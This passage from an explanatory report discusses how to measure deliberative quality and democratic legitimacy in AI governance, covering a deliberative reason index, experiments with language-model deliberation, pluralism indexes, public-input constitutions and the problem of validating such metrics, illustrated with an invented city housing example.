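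Flechtner incorrectly states that the formula gives scores from −1 to 1. Two people who agree completely on considerations and disagree completely on preferences have a gap of 2, so they would score 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. Changing the formula's multiplier from 2 to 1 would give the stated range, and the three residents would then score 0.73.

The published results fit a factor of 2 much better than a factor of 1. Niemeyer and colleagues report that random answers produce a DRI close to 0. With 30 considerations and five options, two people answering at random have an average gap of about 0.44, which gives a DRI of 0.12 with a factor of 2 and 0.56 with a factor of 1. The calculations here therefore use the factor of 2. Niemeyer and colleagues measure each gap as a distance on a graph, which equals the gap used here divided by √2.

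The score for random answers also depends on the survey. With ten options instead of five, it rises to about 0.39, because two long rankings rarely agree or disagree strongly by chance. A DRI of 0.4 could therefore be a good result in one study and no better than chance in another. Kreia Umbelino and Veri's *deliberr* (2026), a free software package for calculating the index, includes a test that compares a group's score with chance. It also has an "original" and an "adjusted" formula and uses the adjusted one by default, so a study needs to state which one it used.

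### What happens when people deliberate

The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, and taking part raised it by 0.113 on average. In the rainforest case it rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before the discussions, the jurors agreed on many of the considerations but not on what to do about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that misleading claims by both environmental and development campaigners had kept people from acting on what they had in common.

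A study in Uppsala, Sweden, gives the best evidence that discussion itself raises the DRI. The score rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the survey twice. Most of the other forums had no control group. Niemeyer and colleagues also accept that information alone can raise the score somewhat, and that its effect is hard to separate from the effect of discussion.

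The scores rose most in forums that began with group building, for example by having participants write their own rules for the discussion. Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, extended the analysis to 22 forums with 427 people and found a large average improvement of 0.89 standard deviations. They also found that scores tended to rise less, or fall, in forums that used voting, involved interest groups or had a strong influence on the final decision.

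Giving residents real power over the city's housing rule makes the process more inclusive, but it may also encourage them to campaign for their own side instead of considering other people's reasons. The analysis can't establish what caused the weaker results, because it covers only 22 forums and they differ in many ways.

### How a group can score well for bad reasons

A group's reasons and choices can be consistent even when they rest on a false belief. Suppose all the residents believe a false rumour that most newcomers lie on their applications, and therefore rank rule Q, which puts need first, near the bottom. They agree on both the consideration and the rule, so the rumour does not lower their DRI. Niemeyer and colleagues expect discussion to remove indefensible claims because participants hold each other to account for the facts, but this only works if a participant knows the claim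 is false and is willing to object.

The index doesn't measure whether people's reasons support their choices. Suppose a printing error swaps the names of rules P and Q on every ballot, so that everyone who cares most about need ranks the waiting-time rule first. Every pair of residents would still agree as much as before, so the DRI wouldn't change.

Two hostile camps can also get a perfect DRI of 1. If people agree completely with their own camp and disagree completely with the other, on both considerations and preferences, every gap is 0. This is partly intentional, since the index should give high scores to clear disagreement as well as agreement. But camps that understand each other's reasons get the same score as camps that simply repeat their party's arguments and vote for its policies.

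The score can rise because dissenters leave. If Ben doesn't return for the second survey, Ana and Carla are the only pair left, and the DRI rises from 0.47 to 1 although nobody has changed their mind. In one of the 19 forums, the DRI improved after the firmest climate sceptics walked out. Niemeyer and colleagues' analysis includes survey answers from only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated. The city should therefore compare the same people before and after, and report who dropped out. Even then, a meeting without newcomers could score well from the start.

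Finally, researchers have to choose the considerations, usually from interviews and media coverage, and Flechtner warns that a missing one can distort the score. Suppose the survey doesn't mention children's health. Two mothers give the same answers to every statement, but one ranks rule Q much higher because her son has asthma. The index treats the pair as inconsistent, although each has a good reason for her choice.

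To cover more views, Flechtner had a language model draft statements from news articles for a Swiss citizens' assembly on healthcare costs. This draws on far more material than a few interviews provide, but it can still miss concerns that newspapers rarely cover. The city could ask groups A, B and C to add statements before the first survey.

### Can language models deliberate with each other?

Flechtner used the DRI to test groups of language models, drawing on an earlier benchmark study, *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch* (2026). The 12 topics came from real citizens' assemblies, so answers to the same surveys were available from 407 people. Flechtner tested 11 configurations of models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Two configurations mixed models from different developers. Five agents answered the survey, discussed the topic for two rounds and answered the survey again.

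Each configuration was tested on each topic under three conditions: no discussion, a basic prompt telling the agents to deliberate, and a detailed prompt that also asked them to give reasons, engage with each other's arguments and avoid premature consensus. Each combination was run five times, giving 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs.

| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (AQuA) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
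| Change in DRI | +0.03 with the detailed prompt | +0.10 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 with the detailed prompt, +0.37 with the basic one | −1.21 |

Diversity here is the average distance between two participants' survey answers. The human AQuA score comes from a separate European deliberative poll, and the other human figures come from the 12 assemblies.

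The models' discussions were about as good as people's, but their reasons and choices became only slightly more consistent with each other. Flechtner found that the agents were respectful and gave plenty of reasons but rarely defended incompatible positions. Their apparent disagreements usually developed different parts of the same view.

Even the small DRI gain is uncertain. With the detailed prompt, the gain averaged 0.029 across all topics. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which summarises the same simulations, gives p = 0.005 for this gain, which remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.015). But the 95% interval that allows for the choice of topics includes zero (−0.004 to 0.076), and no gain on a single topic remained significant after correction. The discussions probably helped slightly on these 12 topics, but they might not help on others. With the basic prompt,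 there was no reliable gain.

The estimated gain was largest, at about 0.24, for a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It was negative for Swiss healthcare reform and for begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that the models do worst where values conflict most. This is plausible, but it relies on estimates for individual topics, which are too noisy to trust.

The study's design also limits the comparison with people. In most configurations, all five agents ran on similar models with the same instructions, at a temperature setting that minimises random variation. This partly explains their low diversity, though the mixed groups still reached only 9.5, about half the human level. Nearly identical agents also start with small gaps, which leaves less room for the DRI to rise. The second survey reminded the agents of their earlier answers, which may have made them less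 likely to change those answers.

Other research has found that models converge too much rather than too little. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites a study of simulated debates in which language models moved closer together than people did. The two findings may be compatible, because agents can settle on the same side of a debate while their answers to dozens of survey items drift apart.

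### Giving the models different views

Giving agents different views should help if the problem is that they all think alike. Flechtner tried this in a pilot of 60 deliberations, using three topics and two models. For each topic, a program sorted real participants' answers into five clusters, and a language model wrote a description of each cluster's viewpoint. Each agent in a group received one of the five descriptions.

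| | Agents with assigned views | People |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity before discussion | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| Change in DRI | −0.058 (not significant) | +0.099 |
| Change in agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Change in agreement on preferences | −0.008 (not significant) | +0.104 |

The agents were now more diverse than people, but their DRI didn't improve. They came to agree more on the considerations but not on what to do, whereas people's agreement on what to do grew more than their agreement on the considerations. Flechtner interprets this to mean that the models adjust their reasons to fit their preferences. But that should have made their reasons and preferences more consistent and raised the DRI, so the simpler reading is that the agents' preferences didn't follow their reasons.

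The pilot also exaggerated the differences between people. On the energy topic, the five clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, but each got a fifth of the agents, so a view held by one participant got as many agents as a view held by 14. The descriptions may also have overstated people's opinions. The model that wrote them was told that a cluster's rating of each defining statement was "very high" or "very low", even though in one case the cluster's average was only 0.64 standard deviations above the average for all participants. The agents were also told to hold their assigned view consistently, so the pilot was a poor test of whether they would change their minds.

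### How 54 models compare with individual people

Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025) gave the survey to 54 language models, without any discussion, and compared their answers with those of 526 people who had taken part in 24 deliberations. They scored each model on how well its reasons and preferences fitted together with those of the people in the same forum. According to Flechtner's summary, the models averaged 0.18 and people 0.34. People scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases.

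The results were less one-sided for individual models. People consistently outscored 23 of the 54, and the other 31 performed about as well as people on average. Larger, newer and reasoning-enabled models didn't do systematically better.

The people had an advantage because they answered after hearing evidence and discussing it, while the models had done neither. A comparison with people's answers before deliberation would be fairer. A low score also doesn't prove that a model reasons badly, since it could connect its reasons and preferences in a sensible way that the people in that forum didn't share. But a low score is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a model to represent absent citizens, because the model would link reasons to policies differently from the people it represents.

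### What the index could show about an AI system

The index is more useful for measuring how an AI system affects a group of people than for grading the system itself. It could help settle Flechtner's doubt about whether people who endorse the Habermas Machine's statements have reasoned together.

The city could test an AI moderator by randomly assigning 80 groups of 12 residents to the AI or a human moderator. Everyone would answer the same survey before and after discussing the housing rules. Suppose the DRI rises from 0.30 to 0.40 in the groups with a human moderator and from 0.30 to 0.32 in those with the AI. The estimated effect of using the AI instead of a person is then 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08. In Niemeyer and colleagues' data, the effect of deliberation varied between forums with a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the effect varied as much between the city's groups, the city would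 have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 with 40 groups per moderator.

The city should measure the diversity of residents' answers in the same experiment. If the AI moderator raised the DRI while making everyone's answers nearly identical, it might have persuaded residents to adopt its own view. Residents who had learned from each other could still disagree, but would better understand why.

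The index can't assess a single decision, such as one applicant's place on the list, because it compares pairs of people. Residents could discuss rule P for three days and finish with a DRI of 0.9, but the system could still put an applicant in the wrong place by misreading the date on her form.

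## Rating the process that sets an AI system's rules

Suppose two cities use rule Q, buy the same software and send applicants the same letters. In the first city, residents debated the rule and their elected council voted for it. In the second, the software company made rule Q the default setting, and nobody at the housing office changed it. Every test of the rankings or the letters would give the two cities the same score, but many people would say that only the first city's rule is legitimate. If they are right, legitimacy depends on how a rule was chosen, and no test of outputs can establish it.

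*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) lists three common justifications for democracy: it makes the use of power legitimate, it shares power in a way that respects people's equality, and it improves decisions because more people contribute what they know. A city can check whether decisions improved by looking at the results. Results don't show whether the other two justifications are met, because those concern who holds power, and the software company has the same power over applicants whether its default works well or badly.

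A fair process can still produce a bad rule, as in the school admissions example, so the city needs to rate the outputs as well as the process.

### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from who takes part, throughput legitimacy from how the process handles what they contribute, and output legitimacy from the results. The city could measure each with one indicator:

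| Type | Indicator | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Newcomers' share of participants, divided by their share of those affected | 5% / 10% = 0.5 |
| Throughput | Share of residents' proposals that received a published reply with reasons | 360 / 400 = 0.90 |
| Output | Share of households at risk of homelessness that got a flat within six months | 70%, up from 55% under the old rule |

The output indicator favors one side of the dispute over the housing list. Someone who thinks joining a queue entitles people to be served in turn would rather count how many people waited longer than ten years. Both sides can more easily accept the input and throughput indicators, which is one practical reason to rate procedures when people disagree about results.

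*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines input legitimacy as participants' belief that the process collected input from an appropriate group and counted it appropriately. This is a kind of perceived legitimacy, so measuring it calls for a survey. The indicators in the table are facts about the process that participants may not know.

### How much power the public has

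Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework rates how much power an authority has handed to democratic processes. They define a democratic process as one that treats participants as equals at an essential stage. They modeled the levels on the scale for self-driving cars, in which control passes from the driver to the software.

| Level | What it requires | Housing example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority decides alone | The housing office writes the rule |
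| L1 | A democratic process informs the authority, which decides when to hold it and what to do with the result | Residents make recommendations |
| L2 | The process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it in a way fixed beforehand | Residents write the rule, and the office can veto it on published grounds |
| L3 | The decision binds the authority if it is feasible and answers the question set | The office must adopt the residents' rule |
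| L4 | Binding processes start automatically under set conditions | A new panel meets whenever the city replaces the software |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes, with checks and balances | Residents' bodies decide when to call a panel and how to run it |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues place the regular binding decisions that Meta's Oversight Board makes about individual posts at L4, but its broader policy advice is only L1. Meta's deliberative forums on AI are also L1. The board's decisions about posts therefore rank above the forums, even though the board is small, appointed and not designed to represent the public, while the forums recruited more than a thousand people for that purpose.

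The framework deals with this by describing quality separately, in a "system card" that covers the quality of the process (for example, whether participants are representative and well informed), the authority's ability to hand over power, and public trust. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher level too early can bind an authority to a poorly made decision. They think the moral case for giving up power is strongest where a decision affects third parties, people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. The housing list seems to meet all three conditions.

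### Scoring what developers publish

The AI Pluralism Index turns evidence about a developer's practices into a single number. Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, defines pluralism as the degree to which affected people can shape an AI system's objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. The index has four equally weighted pillars:

- **Participatory governance:** whether affected people's input leads to documented decisions.
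- **Inclusivity and diversity:** for example, language coverage, accessibility and test results for different groups.
- **Transparency:** what the developer discloses about a system's purpose, data and limitations.
- **Accountability:** for example, independent audits, appeals and reports on incidents.

Each pillar contains several indicators. Where partial credit is possible, a developer gets 1 for a well-documented practice, 0.5 for partial evidence and 0 for none. Only public documents count. A consultation earns credit only if the developer has published how it responded and completed at least one cycle from input to decision.

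Much of the evidence is missing, so the index calculates several scores. Suppose a pillar has ten indicators, and coders find evidence for four of them, with scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0:

Known-only score = 2 / 4 = 0.50

Evidence score = 2 / 10 = 0.20

The evidence score counts the six unknown indicators as 0. Counting them as 1 gives an upper limit of 8/10 = 0.80. Coverage, the share of indicators with evidence, is 40%.

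In the pilot, which used evidence collected up to September 2025, OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32, with about 40% coverage. Anthropic scored 0.20 with about 28% coverage. Stability AI, Mistral AI and Google DeepMind scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and several others, including Meta and the volunteer research project BigScience, scored about 0.14.

These figures give little basis for a ranking. If coverage were the same in every pillar, OpenAI's score could lie anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78, depending on the missing evidence. The scoring guide also gives 0 when coders find no verifiable document, while the formulas treat missing evidence as unknown, so the known-only score depends on whether coders record a gap as 0 or as unknown. Mushkani recommends that buyers use the evidence score, which at least gives developers a reason to publish more.

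### How the weights change the ranking

Equal weights look neutral, but they can decide who comes first. Suppose two developers receive these scores:

| | Participation | Inclusivity | Transparency | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Developer Y | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

X publishes a lot and consults little, while Y does the reverse.

| Weights | Developer X | Developer Y |
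|---|---|---|
| 25% for each pillar | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 40% for participation, 20% for each of the others | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 40% for transparency, 20% for each of the others | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Y ranks first if participation gets more than about 32% of the weight and the other three pillars split the rest equally. There is a decent case for giving participation more than that, because the index defines pluralism as people's ability to shape AI systems, and publishing a document doesn't give them that ability. The index's own checks include leaving out one pillar at a time to see whether the ranking changes. Buyers should look at the four pillar scores as well as the total.

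### Choices that come before the score

Before anyone can score a public consultation, its organisers have to decide what to collect and from whom. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* analyses these decisions with a framework called COMAL, which stands for criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. In a talk of the same name, Kasirzadeh (2024) explains that developers have to decide what counts as a value, whose values to collect, how to measure them and how to combine them. Developers also need grounds for thinking each choice is legitimate, and Kasirzadeh finds that projects rarely make those grounds explicit.

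In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to pluralism hides an approach based on a single set of values. To prevent this, the paper proposes a "value card" for each system, based on the parts of the framework.

The COMAL paper also sketches metrics for the breadth and depth of pluralism in an AI system. For the housing list, a simple version could cover the city's choices of criteria, origin, measurement and aggregation. Breadth would be the share of these choices for which the city considered more than one option, and depth would be the share that residents could change. If the city compared options for all four but let residents change only the criteria, it would score 4/4 for breadth and 1/4 for depth.

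### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-known attempt to train a model on rules from the public shows how many such choices one project involves. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. They asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions using Polis. In COMAL's terms, they made these choices:

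| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Short statements about how a chatbot should behave |
| Origin | 1,002 US adults with some familiarity with generative AI |
| Measurement | Votes to agree, disagree or pass |
| Aggregation | Group-informed consensus, the product of support across opinion groups |
| Legitimacy | Every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote |

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. They kept the statements with the highest consensus scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cutoff score at 0.723. With two opinion groups, a statement with 85% support in each would have just about reached that cutoff.

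About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on language and maths tests. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, but its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. The model with the company's rules would therefore score higher on a test of distributional pluralism, even though the public had more say over the other model's rules.

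The study did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution, and a good process for writing rules is of limited use if the model does not follow them.

Ovadya and colleagues consider the project an example of moving from L0 to L1, since it informed Anthropic's decisions without binding the company. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. The process could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed its criteria for editing and rejecting principles in advance, or L3 if it had promised to adopt the result.

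### Asking participants whether the process was fair

Klingefjord and colleagues ran an early study in which participants judged the process. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive requests for advice, including one about abortion. It asked what people paid attention to when making such choices, and summarised each person's answers on a card. Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser in a given situation. The result was a "moral graph", which links each value to those that people considered wiser.

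In the study, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. These figures are high for such divisive topics, but they don't show whether a simpler process would have done as well. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work, so participants judged a map of values rather than an AI system's behaviour.

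Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, published in November, compare three processes directly. They recruited 746 Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Each person helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways, in random order and on different topics:

- **Direct discussion:** The participant discussed the budget with four AI agents, each playing an invented person.
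- **Agent representation:** An AI agent interviewed the participant and then took part in the discussion for them.
- **Single model:** One model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget by itself.

Participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10 for satisfaction, agent representation 6.9 and the single model 6.1. To see how close the agents came to direct discussion, the researchers calculated how much of its advantage over the single model they recovered:

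Share recovered = (agents − single model) / (direct discussion − single model)

The study reports that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% comes from one of three satisfaction measures, and the study's effect sizes, in standard deviations, give lower figures for the other two:

| Measure | Agents' lead over single model | Direct discussion's lead over single model | Share recovered |
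|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The fairness result is more convincing, because the difference between agents and direct discussion wasn't statistically significant. However, each discussion involved only one real person, whether that person spoke directly or through an agent. The study didn't include discussions between humans, and participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer agents to that kind of discussion.

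Agents can also give some people more influence than others. In a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues measured how closely the final budget matched what each invented person wanted. If someone wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 30/30/20/20, the match was 90 out of 100. The match improved when people told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or if they ran on Claude Opus 5.

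Participants can't easily notice any of this, so a high fairness rating doesn't rule it out. A city that used agents could give every applicant the same model and message limit and rotate the speaking order.

### Participants aren't everyone affected

People who take part in a consultation may rate it more highly because someone listened to them. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 people affected by the housing list take part, and 89% of them call the process fair. If only 45% of the other 9,500 agree, then about 47% of everyone affected considers it fair. The city should therefore survey people who didn't take part, after telling them how the process worked.

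Organisers may also exclude people for practical reasons. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial without the filter had produced poor data. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* notes that this raises questions about how representative the group was. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter wouldn't cause much bias, citing a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the survey suggests the filter could have excluded a large minority, and AI systems affect those people too.

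### Consultation may change nothing

A company can run a careful consultation and then do what it had already planned. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what happened to public input. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers to sensitive requests. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time.

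OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some of its reasons concerned risks that people ranking single answers would be unlikely to consider, such as mass political persuasion. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

If a company changes few rules after consulting the public, it may have ignored what people said, or people may already agree with most of its rules. To tell the difference, outsiders need to know what participants asked for and why the company refused. Companies score higher on the AI Pluralism Index if they publish this, but a company could reply to every proposal and adopt none. Indexes tend to measure disclosure better than influence because it is easier to check that a reply exists than to find out whether a proposal made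 any difference.

### Categories that nobody could contest

People can have real influence over a rule without having any say in the categories it uses. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism, in which a system's outputs reflect diverse views, from procedural pluralism, in which affected people also have authority over the categories, the evidence and later revisions. A system can have outcome pluralism without procedural pluralism. Mushkani calls the resulting problem "ontological flattening", in which a system reduces a contested idea to a fixed category, discards the disagreement about it and gives the people affected no real way to challenge the result.

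One of Mushkani's examples is a project to generate images of inclusive public spaces. People from 30 community organisations came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority votes to turn them into training data. People preferred the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer could mean that the images were equally good, or that nobody can judge from a picture whether a street feels safe. The training method required a winner and a loser, so it could not represent that distinction.

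Every AI system has to simplify, and Mushkani accepts this where the system has a limited scope, keeps a record of dissent and lets people appeal or revise its categories. The housing system might define a household as the people registered at one address. A father whose children live with him half the week would then count as a household of one under either rule P or rule Q. He could take part in every meeting about the rules without getting to discuss the definition that keeps him in a one-room flat. The city should open such definitions to debate along with the rules, and let applicants appeal against them later.

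### Tracing which inputs changed the rules

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that anyone should be able to trace a model's behaviour back to the values behind it and the process that produced those values. The city could apply this idea by keeping a public register that lists each proposal, the proposer's residence group, the city's decision and reasons, and the exact words of the rule that changed. Letters to applicants could cite the relevant clause so that applicants could look up its origin.

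The register would show whose proposals had an effect. Suppose it contains these figures:

| Group | Proposals | Received a reply with reasons | Changed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: more than ten years | 260 | 234 (90%) | 39 (15%) |
| B: three to ten years | 120 | 108 (90%) | 18 (15%) |
| C: less than three years | 20 | 18 (90%) | 0 |

None of the newcomers' 20 proposals changed anything, even though the city answered every group equally often and the throughput indicator of 0.90 looks fair. If each proposal had a 15% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of all 20 failing would be about 4% (0.85²⁰). The city should look at its reasons for rejecting them, though this isn't proof of unfair treatment, since the newcomers' proposals may have been harder to carry out.

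The city would need to publish its own draft before the consultation starts. Otherwise it could leave out changes it already planned and later credit them to residents. It should also count identical proposals once, so that a campaign can't inflate its group's figures with duplicates.

Some changes will affect only a rule's wording. The city could identify these by running the system on the same 1,000 past applications with and without each change. If a change moves no household up or down the list, it may still make the rule clearer, but it shouldn't count as influence over who gets a home.

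## Validating a metric without assuming its conclusion

Anyone can check a kitchen scale with a one-kilogram weight. The city can't check its measurements of letters this way, because no letter has a known acceptability score. It could calculate coverage, acceptance and the quality of its reasons correctly and still not know whether any of these numbers reflects what people have good reason to accept.

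### Why no standard seems good enough

Written out as an argument, the difficulty looks like this:

1. To validate a metric of acceptability, researchers have to compare it with a standard of acceptability.
2. The standard is either what people accept or what a moral theory says they should accept.
3. People sometimes accept what they have good reason to reject, because they lack information, enjoy the flattery or have learned to expect little.
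4. Thoughtful people reject every moral theory that is detailed enough to score a decision.
5. So neither standard can show that the metric is right.

Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, finds that studies of acceptance can miss morally important features of a technology, especially when its risks fall on other countries or later generations, and that ethical analyses often leave out what the people concerned think. Taebi concludes that good governance needs both.

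The argument's last step is its weakest, because two unreliable sources can still be informative together. Suppose two witnesses each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely to be right. If they make their mistakes independently, an answer they agree on is right about 84% of the time (0.49/(0.49 + 0.09)). If one witness copies the other, the figure stays at 70%.

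Circular validation means checking a metric against a standard that already contains the assumption under test. It resembles asking the witness who copied.

### Four kinds of circle

A score can depend on the same judgements that researchers use to test it. In OvertonBench, participants' ratings define coverage, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues use the same ratings to test the automated version. The test shows how well a model predicts the ratings, but not whether the ratings accurately reflect what the answer contains. Suppose residents give 5 out of 5 to a charming answer that barely mentions their view and deserves a 2. A judge model that correctly gives it a 2 would be counted as three points off, so the test would favour a model that predicts 5.

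A metric's designer can also choose whose opinions serve as the standard. Hewitt and colleagues took 34 of the 65 proposals in DeliberationBench from Meta's forum on chatbots, and one of the six models they tested is Meta's. The connection is loose, since the researchers work at universities and also used three polls on other subjects. But a company could recruit a panel from its satisfied users, train a chatbot on the panel's considered opinions, and report that the chatbot agrees with the considered opinions of a second panel recruited the same way. Every figure could be accurate, but both panels would leave out people who had stopped using the product.

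A judge model may make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates. Henselmans and colleagues present the agreement between their two judge models as validation of their measure. But if both judges have learned to treat a fair concession as a weak argument, they will agree and both be wrong. People who review the judges' disagreements won't see those errors.

Finally, a process can be used to approve the metric that rates it. Suppose the city's residents' panel adopts a scoring guide for consultations that gives residents' panels the highest score. *What is legitimate decision support?* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2022) describes a similar problem in Rawls's theory. Rawls wanted justifications to be acceptable to all "reasonable" citizens, but left it to reasonable citizens to clarify what "reasonable" means. The philosopher David Estlund objected that many different groups could each call themselves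 reasonable on those terms. The meaning of "reasonable" then depends on which group defines it.

Self-assessment still has some value. If the panel gave its own process a low mark, the city would have strong evidence that something was wrong, though outsiders can learn much less from a high mark.

### How scientists came to trust thermometers

Scientists faced this kind of circle when they tried to measure temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in a 2004 book. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the problem, explains that scientists can't observe temperature directly, so they infer it from something they can see, such as the height of a column of liquid. This requires a law that relates height to temperature, but they can't test the law without already knowing the temperature.

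In practice, thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can match at the freezing and boiling points of water but differ at every temperature in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one 26°C.

In 1772, the natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true temperature scale by mixing hot and cold water and calculating what the mixture's temperature should be. At a calculated 40 degrees, halfway up an 80-degree scale, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed in his calculation that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. The chemist John Dalton disputed this assumption, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

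In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when built differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers made with different glass read 354.0°C and 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other, so Regnault preferred air. Their agreement didn't prove that air thermometers were correct, and Granados Mateo stresses in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that no final proof ever came.

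Regnault even used a mercury thermometer to correct for the small amount of air in the apparatus's thin tubes. This was safe because an error there would hardly affect the result.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists use their existing standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the original. People first judged temperature by touch, but they now trust a thermometer over someone whose cold hands make lukewarm water feel hot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that Chang doesn't consider this circularity vicious because the instruments and the theory fit together better with each round. It seems vicious only if one expects measurement to start without assumptions.

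The comparison with acceptability is encouraging but imperfect. Regnault's test assumes that an object has only one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong. But two residents can reasonably disagree about rule P, which puts waiting time first. Researchers can still apply the test to a quantity with a single value, such as the share of newcomers who accept rule P after hearing the case against it. If two surveys put this share at 20% and 60%, at least one is wrong.

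### Validating a measure without a perfect criterion

Psychologists faced a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which have no definitive test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue that when no criterion is fully valid, researchers should work out what else would be true if the test measured the trait and check as many of those predictions as they can, instead of looking for a more ultimate criterion.

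In their example, a new test is meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.45 with how tense acquaintances think the test-takers are, 0.55 with how much electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes it unlikely that the test really measures academic ambition. None of these results defines anxiety, and each could mislead alone, but together they make a good case that the test measures proneness to anxiety.

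Researchers can come to trust a test over the criterion they first used to support it. Psychologists initially valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would look for whatever was holding the child back or misleading the teachers rather than conclude that the test had failed. A metric of acceptability could develop in the same way. Researchers might start by checking it against what people say they accept and later find that it predicts which decisions people come to regret accepting.

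*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, by Campbell and Fiske (1959), adds that the evidence has to come from different methods. They treat reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. By this standard, agreement between two judge models from the same family is mostly evidence of reliability.

They illustrate the danger with a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each child more than any particular trait.

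The city could look for the same pattern in its letters. Suppose residents and trained raters both score 200 letters for the quality of their reasons and for friendliness:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Residents on reasons, raters on reasons | 0.30 |
| Residents on reasons, residents on friendliness | 0.75 |
| Residents on reasons, raters on friendliness | 0.40 |

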